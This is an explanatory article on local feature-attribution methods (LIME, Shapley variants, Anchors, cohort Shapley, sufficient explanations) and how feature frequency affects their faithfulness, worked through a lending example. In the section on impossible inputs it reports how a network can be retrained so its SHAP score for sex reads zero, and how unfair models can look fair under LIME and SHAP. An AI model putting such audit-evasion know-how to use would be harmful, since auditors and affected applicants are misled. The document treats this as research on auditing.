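# Dataset frequency and the faithfulness of local feature-attribution explanations

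## Local attributions, feature frequency and faithfulness

A local feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Developers use the scores to trace a model's mistakes, clinicians use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and lenders use them to give rejected applicants a reason.

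A feature's dataset frequency is the share of rows in which the feature, or a particular value of it, occurs. Attribution methods differ in whether they use it at all. Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant, and the attribution ranks a tax lien (a government claim on property for unpaid tax) as the top feature. From that score, the applicant or an auditor can perhaps learn that the model responds strongly to liens, or that the application would have passed without this one. The score does not show that liens matter much to the lender's decisions as a whole, since only 0.1% of the lender's records contain one. Nor does it show how much data the model's response is based on, which would be about ten liens in a training set of 10,000 rows.

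A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the product of coefficient and value seems an obvious score for a feature. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that this score compares the feature's value with zero, which may not be a meaningful alternative. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no single coefficient per feature, so a method has to change the input and record how the output changes. Some of the altered inputs are off-distribution, meaning that the data would rarely or never contain them, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model still returns an output for these inputs, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, describe it as extrapolation because the model never trained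 on such cases.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to query it. For a text classifier it works as follows. LIME represents the document as a list of the words present and makes several thousand copies, deleting a random selection of words from each. It runs the model on every copy. It then gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x,

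π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

and fits a linear model g, with no more than K words in it, that makes the weighted error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here f is the classifier and z′ records which words the copy kept. The coefficients of the linear model g are the attribution. g is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, and it is meant to match the classifier only near the input in question.

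The text version of LIME does not use the dataset. Its running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, and a word's frequency can affect its score only through what the classifier learned in training. In an example from the same 2016 paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the reasons for a prediction. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. This showed that the problem was a flaw in the whole dataset rather than an oddity in one post, but finding it required a count of the training set, which LIME does not perform.

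For tables, LIME does use the training data. According to the documentation for its software package, lime, it perturbs a numerical feature by drawing from a normal distribution with that column's training mean and standard deviation, and a categorical feature by drawing from its training distribution. About five of 5,000 perturbed loan applications would therefore carry a tax lien. The sampling reflects how often each value occurs but ignores the links between columns, so LIME can still generate the 22-year-old with thirty years in one job.

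### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work that day. An employee's fair share is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins a group. With d players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

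where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weight looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Line the players up in random order and let them join one at a time; the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average, over all possible orders, of the change that i makes on arrival. The shares always add up to the total, and a player who never changes anything gets zero.

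Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on this rule, with features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the method also needs a definition of v(S), the payoff when the model has only the features in S.

The simplest choice is to fill every absent feature from one fixed reference profile, which may involve no data at all. Two other choices draw on a dataset. The marginal value function is

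v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, takes the remaining values from a row of the reference sample, and averages the model's output over many such rows. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The conditional value function averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in a subset S. It agrees with the marginal value function when the features are independent of one another. Otherwise the two can give different Shapley values for the same model and input.

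A small version of the lender's model illustrates the difference. A tax lien adds 4 points to the risk score, and a high card balance, which half of all applicants have, adds 2. The rejected applicant has both, for a score of 6.

| Stand-in for absent features | Tax lien | High balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile with neither | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Marginal | 3.996 | 1 | 4.996 |
| Conditional, features independent | 3.996 | 1 | 4.996 |
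| Conditional, everyone with a lien also has a high balance | 4.494 | 0.502 | 4.996 |

The total falls from 6 to 4.996 because the last three rows compare the applicant with the average applicant, who scores 1.004. In the marginal calculation, each feature is credited for how far it departs from the average, so the common feature loses half its score and the rare one loses almost nothing. In the last row, the lien's value of 4.494 is the average of its gains in the two possible orders. When the lien is added first, it also implies a high balance, so the expected score rises from 1.004 to 6. When it is added second, the expected score rises from 2.008 to 6. The lien is therefore credited with some of the points that the model assigns to the balance. Chen and colleagues note that conditional values spread credit among correlated features even if the model does not use all of them.

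A fixed profile and the marginal function can both give the model off-distribution inputs, because they combine feature values regardless of whether those values occur together. The conditional function avoids such inputs in principle, but it requires an estimate of the conditional distribution, and ten liens in 10,000 rows provide little data for that estimate. Chen and colleagues recount that Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and then proposed the marginal one as a practical substitute. The marginal version is now the default in KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP algorithm.

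### Anchors

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule instead of a list of scores. It is not strictly an attribution method, but it also picks out features for a single prediction, and researchers often compare it with LIME and SHAP. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a set of conditions that the input meets and that is enough, with high probability, to fix the prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", because the model almost always classifies text containing both as positive.

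A rule A has a precision and a coverage, which both depend on the perturbation distribution that altered inputs are drawn from. Precision is the probability that an altered input satisfying A receives the same prediction as the original. Coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies A. The goal is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision, set at 0.95 in the 2018 paper. An exhaustive search would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises estimated precision the most, until the rule reaches the required precision.

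For tabular data, the algorithm draws its perturbations from a validation dataset. It holds the features in the rule fixed and samples the rest of the row as a whole, much as the marginal value function does. A rule about tax liens would therefore be tested mostly on rows whose other values come from people without liens. However, the rule's coverage could not exceed 0.001, which would show readers how few applicants it concerns. Neither LIME nor SHAP reports anything comparable.

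In text the link to the data is weaker. The 2018 paper describes replacing words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official software, as of February 2023, by default replaces each such word with a placeholder for an unknown word with probability one half. The default search also leaves out coverage, which can take a lot of computation and requires a corpus that the user often doesn't have. It looks for the shortest rule instead, on the reasoning that short rules tend to cover more. In their restaurant-review example, the rule "great, not, bad, fine" has a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the reviews contain all four words. A rule of four much rarer words would have counted as equally short. Word frequencies can also affect the explanation through the classifier's own word weights, as the closed-form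 results for LIME and Anchors show precisely.

### Faithfulness and its tests

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. For example, the tax lien is a sensible reason to refuse credit, so most people would believe the list whether or not the model had used the lien.

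Researchers have no true attribution to compare an explanation against, so they test it by altering the input and measuring how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes the top-scored features and measures how far the output falls, while a retention test keeps only those features and measures how much of the output remains. Correlation tests replace random groups of features and check whether the sum of each group's scores correlates with the change in output. Infidelity, a related but stricter measure, is the squared difference between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change.

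These tests can give conflicting results. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) group eight published tests by whether they require scores to match changes in output, disturbing the chosen features to change the output, or the chosen features to be enough to sustain the output. They construct a model that outputs 20 for an input with four features, all present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The results for three candidate explanations are as follows.

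| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Output lost when only the top two remain (low is good) | Output lost on deleting the top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The first feature has by far the largest effect when deleted alone, yet the explanations that score best on retention and on deletion both leave it out of their top two. All three tests use the same replacement values and compute their quantities exactly, so they disagree because they measure different things. The model is artificial, and the proof shows only that such reversals can happen, not how often they do.

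Sarpong and Commey observe that curves tracking a model's output as features are removed or restored depend on the values the tester substitutes for the missing features. In the lender's model, removing the high balance lowers the risk score by 2 points if the tester sets it to "no", and by 1 point on average if the tester draws a value from the records. The fixed-profile and marginal calculations gave the high balance these same scores, 2 and 1 respectively. A deletion test can therefore favour whichever attribution shares its assumption about absent features, which makes it an unreliable way to choose between them.

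Deletion can also mislead by producing off-distribution inputs, because the output may fall due to the unusual input rather than the loss of an important feature. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the features throughout the training data and retraining the model. This addresses the distribution problem, but the retrained model is no longer the one whose prediction needed explaining. Sarpong and Commey also cite 2020 tests by Tomsett and colleagues, in which a method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

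Shanklin and colleagues do not think that a better measure will end the disagreement. They argue that an explanation can't be judged for accuracy until someone specifies what it claims, which depends on how it will be used. For example, US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. They argue that this explanation should compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because it has to show why the applicant fell short of that threshold.

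Researchers can accept all of this and still disagree about the tax lien. Some hold that an attribution should describe only the model, so a lien that moved the score belongs at the top, however few applicants have one. Others want explanations to rest on inputs that the data support, and they distrust attributions computed from profiles no applicant has. A third group thinks neither rule is right in general and asks whoever explains a prediction to choose a reference population that suits the purpose and to state it. These views differ on three questions: whether methods that ignore the data distribution overrate rare features, whether using the distribution fixes this, and whether an explanation built on one set of data stays faithful when feature frequencies change. One measure of faithfulness is sufficiency, the probability that other inputs to which the explanation applies receive the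 same prediction.

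## The case for explaining the model and leaving frequency out

By the time a rejected applicant asks for a reason, the lender's trained model is a fixed function. It computes a risk score from the applicant's values, and that score would be the same however many other people had a tax lien. People who want explanations to describe only the model start from this fact. They want to know why the model gave this output for this input, and the number of similar inputs in the records is not part of the answer.

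Doctors reason about causes in much the same way. Arsenic poisoning is rare, so a doctor with no test results should suspect something more common first. Once the laboratory finds a lethal dose, the rarity of arsenic poisoning has no bearing on what killed the patient. Frequencies help people guess a cause they can't observe, but anyone who can query the lender's model can change the lien field and see whether the score changes.

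Leaving frequency out also has a practical benefit for auditors and applicants. Frequency does affect the model during training, and with so few liens to learn from, the 4 points that the model adds for one may be badly estimated. An auditor would want to find a large weight based on only ten rows. If an attribution method reduced the lien's attribution because liens are rare, the auditor would be less likely to notice the weight, and the applicant might get the wrong reason for the refusal.

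### The Dummy axiom and Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turned part of this view into a formal requirement. They call feature i a dummy if changing its value never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take:

f(xᵢ, x_rest) = f(xᵢ′, x_rest) for all xᵢ, xᵢ′ and x_rest.

The Dummy axiom requires every dummy feature, meaning one that the model ignores, to score zero. Shapley's original rule gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff v(S), but if the payoff depends on the data, a feature that the model ignores can still change it. Conditional Shapley values therefore violate the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from these values that a model uses a feature it was supposed to ignore.

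Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, needs only the model, the input x and a single reference input x′, the baseline. Absent features take their baseline values:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).

This is the fixed-profile calculation that gave the lien 4 points and the high balance 2. Feature frequencies can affect it only through what the model learned. A dummy feature scores zero because replacing its value with the baseline's never changes the output.

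Many methods satisfy the Dummy axiom, so Sundararajan and Najmi add four more requirements:

- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable roles in the model get equal scores if their values match in both the input and the baseline.
- **Affine scale invariance:** a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores alone.
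- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its score.

They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all five axioms, under minor technical conditions. The proof shifts and flips the features until the baseline is zero and the input has no negative values, then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. This turns attribution into a problem of sharing a cost among the users of a service, for which Friedman and Moulin published a uniqueness theorem in 1999. But the result depends on the choice of axioms. If a proportionality requirement replaces demand monotonicity, the only method that qualifies is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients does not use feature frequencies either.

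The theorem does not specify which baseline to use. When there is no obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing many baselines from a distribution and averaging the results. If the baselines come from the reference sample, the average is the marginal Shapley value. It still satisfies the Dummy axiom, because a feature the model does not use gets zero attribution for every baseline and therefore averages to zero.

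### Inputs as causes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also arrive at marginal values, but through causal reasoning. Suppose again that everyone with a lien also has a high card balance. Learning that an applicant has a lien then raises the expected risk score partly because it implies a high balance. But if someone enters a lien in the model's input form and changes nothing else, any rise in the score comes from the lien. Causal inference researchers call the first case observing and the second intervening, and write an intervention as do(X = x), using Judea Pearl's notation.

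Computing the effect of an intervention usually requires knowing how the variables influence one another, and nobody may know how liens and card balances interact in real life. Janzing and co-authors avoid the problem by separating the applicant's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. The real attributes may influence each other in any number of ways. The entered numbers affect the output only through the model's own computation, so fixing some of them leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution. For any set T of fixed features,

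E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

Their simplest example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Marginal values attribute all of that 0.5 to x₁, while conditional values attribute 0.25 to each feature, even though the model never uses x₂.

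Lundberg and Lee had offered the marginal version of SHAP as a substitute for the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version was the right quantity to calculate, and that attempts to get closer to the conditional version were a mistake.

Most software now uses the marginal version of SHAP. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes this version as dominant in recent research and in the most widely used packages. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree ensembles, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

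### A rare feature in a linear model

For a linear model f(x) = b + Σ βⱼxⱼ, the marginal Shapley value has a short formula. Adding feature i to any set S replaces its average value μᵢ with its actual value xᵢ and leaves every other term alone. The payoff therefore changes by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) in every possible order, and so does the average over orders:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

A binary feature with weight w that occurs in a share p of the rows has mean p, so it scores w(1 − p) when present and −wp when absent. The tax lien has w = 4 and p = 0.001, so it scores 3.996 for applicants with a lien and −0.004 for everyone else. If the model also adds 1 point for renting a home, which half of all applicants do, renting scores 0.5 for renters and −0.5 for the others.

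For a renter with a lien, the explanation gives the lien eight times the score it gives renting. The model's weight for the lien is four times its weight for renting. The other factor of two comes from the frequencies, because the comparison with the average applicant halves the score for renting. Baseline Shapley, with a baseline that has neither feature, gives the lien a score of 4 and renting a score of 1.

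Marginal values therefore still depend partly on frequency, and supporters of model-only explanations disagree about whether this matters. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which two independent features have equal weight but occur with frequencies p and q, so they score 1 − p and 1 − q. They count this as a failure of symmetry because a reader could infer that the model gives the two features different weights. Janzing and co-authors answer that the scores explain why an output departs from the average, and that a value further from its own average contributes more to the departure. The dispute is about whether to compare the applicant with a fixed profile or with the average applicant. The choice hardly matters for rare features. A lien that occurred in one row in a million would score 3.999996 instead of 3.996.

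Experiments support this case less than the causal argument does. In 2019, Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to randomly chosen features from a smartphone-sensor dataset and found that conditional values were further from the correct attribution than marginal values were. But they defined the correct attribution as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the marginal value, so the test could only show how much the two differ.

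Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ran a test closer to the lender's case. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They then ranked each applicant's features by score and, starting from the top, replaced up to ten of them with the dataset mean. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This test also favours marginal values by construction, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal score equals the drop in log odds when that feature is set to its mean. The test is still fair if applicants want to know what would move this model's score. The same paper calls being "true to the model" the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, but prefers conditional values when the goal is to learn about the world,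 such as which genes affect the response to a cancer drug.

### Averaging scores over a dataset

Developers often turn local scores into a ranking for the whole model by averaging their absolute values over a dataset. In the linear case, a share p of the rows has a score of size w(1 − p) and the remaining share 1 − p has a score of size wp. The average is

p · w(1 − p) + (1 − p) · wp = 2wp(1 − p).

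This comes to about 0.008 for the lien and 0.5 for renting. The lien's score was eight times that of renting in the explanation for a renter with a lien, but it is about one-sixtieth that of renting in the ranking for the whole model.

Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The 3.996 is how far the lien moved one applicant's score from the average. The 0.008 is how far the lien field moves scores on average across all applicants, nearly all of whom have no lien. Someone deciding whether to contest a refusal needs the 3.996, while the 0.008 is more useful to someone who wants to know what drives the lender's decisions overall. Supporters of model-only explanations can therefore accept a list headed by a feature that appears in one row in a thousand, since the list is for a row that contains it. Treating that list as a ranking for the whole model would be a mistake.

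The opposite mistake is to treat the averaged ranking as a full account of the model. In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues argue that a single average discards most of the information in the scores and may hide harmful behaviour towards a particular group of people. In 2020 they interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten relied on averaged rankings somewhere in their work, although some knew that these rankings miss rare features with a large influence.

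The researchers then trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and ranked its features in several ways. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores. Capital gain came third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, while weekly working hours had a mean of 0.43. But capital gain had one of the three largest scores for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

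The lender's two features show how much depends on the summary. The table's typical range excludes the highest and lowest 5% of scores.

| Summary of the marginal scores | Tax lien | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Score when present | 3.996 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared score | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Range | 4 | 1 |
| Typical range | 0 | 1 |
| Share of rows where it outscores the other feature | 0.1% | 99.9% |

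Whitehouse and colleagues say the mean absolute and mean squared scores are the two most common global summaries. The lien's deficit is a factor of about sixty with the mean absolute score and about sixteen with the mean squared score, because squaring gives extra weight to large scores. The typical range leaves out the lien completely.

When Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers several rankings side by side, the developers became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. But the developers also worried about how long such comparisons would take. Another option is to plot every individual score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends such plots because they separate the size of an effect from how common it is, and reports that they revealed rare but large effects on predicted mortality.

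A model can use a feature even when that feature's average score is exactly zero. The Dummy axiom guarantees only that an unused feature scores zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output depends on the first feature, yet that feature's marginal score is zero at every point in the data. The calculation also evaluates the model off the ring, where they chose its outputs to cancel the effect.

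Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the dataset independently, then compute the scores on the shuffled rows and average them. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature's average absolute score on this shuffled distribution is at most ε. They prove that some function that ignores the feature then matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε on the same distribution. This bound is loose, since with ten features, an average score of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is below 0.1. The average error could also be small even if the error is large for the one applicant in a thousand with a lien.

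### Inputs the model never trained on

The main objection to this view is that marginal and baseline calculations give the model off-distribution inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, since a model may behave erratically outside the region where it was trained. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a dataset containing two features and their product, x₃ = x₁x₂. Replacing x₃ alone almost always produces a row that breaks this equation and so could not occur in real data, but the model's output for that row still enters the explanation.

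The reply is that the model's behaviour on strange inputs is still its behaviour. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes marginal values as true to the model in this sense, because they are computed by querying it on any input, however implausible. Strange rows do no harm in a model that adds up separate terms, because the lien adds 4 points whatever the rest of the row contains, and each term receives only values that occur in the data. The objection therefore matters only for models in which features interact. Even with those models, an odd profile may turn up after deployment. Someone with a lien and a low balance could apply next year even if nobody in the training data had both, and the model would score the application. The shuffling result also supports the reply, because its guarantee depends on testing the model on rows that the data would rarely or never contain.

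People may also find this kind of explanation easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares Shapley variants and reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to one that draws every absent feature independently. That variant produces even more impossible rows than the usual marginal version, and a high clarity rating is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The reply is weaker when the question is about one prediction. It shows that the scores describe the model as a function, but the model's output for an impossible profile may have nothing to do with why it refused this applicant. Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers behind the causal argument, later accepted part of the objection. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) compares two models that take a pair of correlated features. The first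 always outputs x₁. The second outputs x₁ within a region that holds about 99.9% of the data and x₁ + 5x₂ outside it. Both had a test error of zero, but marginal values for the second model ranked x₂ above x₁ at more than half of 500 data points.

Their own method, ManifoldShap, still sets features by intervention but discards any mixed profile that falls outside a chosen region of the data. It ranked x₂ first at only about 10% of the points. It also ranked x₂ first at 4% of the points for the first model, which never uses x₂, so it breaks the Dummy axiom. Taufiq and colleagues say that choosing the size of the region means trading off causal accuracy against robustness to the model's behaviour outside it. The trade-off could be severe for rare features, because the explained input must lie inside the region. A region that covers the most typical 99.9% of the lender's records could leave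 out every applicant with a tax lien, and ManifoldShap could not explain their refusals.

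## The case for explanations supported by the data

A lender has evidence about its model only where it has records. Training fits the model to the rows in the training set, and testing measures its accuracy on more rows of the same kind. Neither step constrains what the model returns for a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Another training run could have produced a different output for that case without changing any decision about a real applicant. People who want explanations supported by the data conclude that such outputs should play no part in the reason an applicant receives.

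Marginal Shapley values include these outputs because they combine values from the applicant's row with values from other people's rows, which Frye and colleagues say is justified only if all the features are independent. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, list some of the combinations that can result: people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. A model may be unreliable for an unusual applicant, but a correct answer still exists, whereas none exists for someone who graduated before birth.

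### Models that differ only on impossible inputs

When features are related, the data satisfy certain equations, and Frye and colleagues point out that adding such an equation to a model changes nothing on real rows. Suppose a model's score is simply the applicant's age in years, and the records also contain age in months. A second model computes

years + 5 · (months − 12 · years).

The term in brackets is zero for every real person, so the two models always agree, and no test on real applicants could distinguish them. For an applicant who is ten years older than average, the marginal values are 10 for years and 0 for months in the first model, but −590 and 600 in the second. The conditional values are 5 and 5 for both models, because each age can be calculated from the other.

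Both formulas give the same decision for everyone who could ever apply, so the difference between them had no effect on the applicant's refusal, even if it matters to someone who wants explanations to describe only the model.

The same freedom lets a developer mislead an auditor. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict high incomes from 1994 census data. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched only the recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its average marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores were similar to the old network's. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that an unfair model can appear fair under both LIME and SHAP because of its outputs on artificial rows.

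In the census example, the better score depends on what the auditor wants to know. Zero correctly indicates that the network does not read the sex column, as the Dummy axiom requires, but it is misleading if the auditor wants to know whether the network's decisions still follow sex through other columns.

### A test with a known answer

Frye and colleagues also built a dataset for which they knew the correct explanation. It had 10,000 rows and 20 features. In a normal row, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every row correctly, so a correct explanation for an outlier had to give its five highest scores to those five features.

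Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The errors arose because the marginal calculation splices rows together. When it combines part of a row whose hidden value is 0 with part of a row whose hidden value is 1, the parts don't match, and the detector correctly flags the result as an outlier. The calculation was therefore comparing each real outlier with many artificial ones.

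The test favored conditional values because the researchers had written the rule that generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distribution. For real data, they had to train a neural network to estimate it. Sarpong and Commey note that this extra model must itself be validated.

Recent evidence from image classifiers is less favourable to this view. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a black image, so its straight path to the photograph passes through unnaturally dark pictures. Several groups have used generative models to bend the path through more realistic images, and reported better explanations. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found that these methods had changed both the starting image and the path. When they kept the new starting images but straightened the path, the explanations were as good or better. Starting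 from random noise, which needs no generative model, also worked as well as or better than the generative methods. Averaging over several noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

Some of those measures delete pixels and so create off-distribution images, and the study does not cover tabular data about applicants. The study is still good evidence that more realistic intermediate inputs do not guarantee a better explanation.

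### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues doubt that anyone can say exactly which rows are possible, so their method, cohort Shapley, uses only observed rows.

1. For each feature, a person decides which values count as similar to the target's value.
2. For a set S of features, the cohort is every row in the data that is similar to the target on all the features in S. If S is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset.
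3. The payoff v(S) is the model's average prediction over that cohort.
4. The usual Shapley formula turns these payoffs into scores.

A feature scores highly if narrowing the cohort to people who resemble the target on that feature changes the average prediction a lot. If all the features are categorical and people resemble the target on a feature only when their values are equal, the scores are the conditional Shapley values for the dataset.

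Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three binary features and the model

f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃),

which outputs 1 for the row (1, 1, 0) and 0 for every other row. The target is (0, 0, 0). Suppose first that all eight possible rows occur equally often. The average prediction is then 1/8. Matching the target on x₃ alone leaves four rows, including (1, 1, 0), and raises the average to 1/4. Any cohort that matches the target on x₁ or x₂ excludes (1, 1, 0), so its average is 0. Averaging the changes over the six possible orders gives −1/12 for x₁, −1/12 for x₂ and 1/24 for x₃. These add up to −1/8, the gap between the target's prediction and the average.

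Now suppose (1, 1, 0) is impossible, leaving seven rows. The model outputs 0 for all of them, so every cohort averages 0 and all three scores are zero. Mase and colleagues do not work out the marginal values for this case, but the same formula gives them.

| Method and data | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley, all eight rows | −1/12 | −1/12 | 1/24 |
| Cohort Shapley, (1, 1, 0) impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
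| Marginal Shapley, (1, 1, 0) impossible | −1/42 | −1/42 | 1/21 |

The marginal scores in the last row come entirely from (1, 1, 0), an input that cannot exist. The calculation creates it by combining the target's x₃ = 0 with the first two values of the real row (1, 1, 1). As a result, each feature gets a nonzero score even though the target's prediction equals the average.

The zeros are less reassuring if (1, 1, 0) is possible but not yet observed. If the lender's records contain no applicant with a lien and a low card balance, cohort Shapley can't show how the model would treat one. Mase and colleagues accept that possible but unobserved combinations could have good uses, but exclude them because they see no reliable way to separate them from impossible ones.

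Cohort Shapley needs a model's predictions but not the model itself, so Mase and colleagues could use it to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida. Race was not an input to the tool. They applied the method to the prediction error, the actual outcome minus the predicted one. Race lowered this error by an average of 3.6 percentage points for Black defendants and raised it by 5.4 points for White defendants. Black defendants therefore reoffended less often than predicted, and White defendants more often. The researchers say the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits, and offer the analysis as an illustration.

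A method that can assign a nonzero score to race in a model that never received it must break the Dummy axiom. Mase and colleagues consider this ability essential for studying fairness, but they also warn that an applicant could get bad advice from such a score, since changing a feature the model ignores can't change the decision.

The method has two practical drawbacks. Exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, and someone has to define similarity. For passengers on the Titanic, the same researchers' earlier paper, *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), required an exact match on sex and ticket class but allowed age and fare to differ by up to a tenth of each feature's range. A different definition would give different cohorts and possibly different scores. Mase and colleagues prefer this approach to using a neural network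 to estimate the distribution, because people can inspect and dispute a definition of similarity one feature at a time.

### Probabilistic sufficient explanations

Some explanations list a few features that are enough to settle the prediction. The strict version, which logicians call a sufficient reason, requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take, even impossible ones. A strict reason may therefore need many features to rule out cases that never arise. The probabilistic version requires only that the prediction stay the same with high probability under the data distribution. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that a probabilistic reason can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest strict one.

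Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, measure sufficiency with the same-decision probability. If z is the part of the input that the explanation keeps, M stands for the missing features and C is the classifier's decision, this is

SDP(z) = P( C(z, M) = C(x) | z ).

The missing features follow their distribution given z, so splices of unrelated rows do not enter. The probability is very hard to compute, even for simple models, and it treats a narrow refusal the same as a clear one. Wang and colleagues therefore search with the expected prediction, EP(z), which is the conditional value function under another name. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, had used it to make predictions for people with missing data, and had already tried it as a way to find sufficient explanations. A high expected prediction also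 guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. If T is the decision threshold and U is the highest output possible once z is fixed, then

SDP(z) > (EP(z) − T) / (U − T).

The search begins with no features. At each step it extends the best candidates by one feature, up to a maximum size k, then ranks the results by expected prediction and keeps the best few. If two candidates tie, it prefers the one that is more common in the data.

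In the lender's model, a tax lien adds 4 points and a high card balance adds 2. Suppose the two features are independent and the lender refuses anyone who scores at least 3. The candidates compare as follows for the applicant who has both features.

| Features kept | Expected score | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|
| High balance | 2.004 | 0.001 |
| Tax lien | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 1 |

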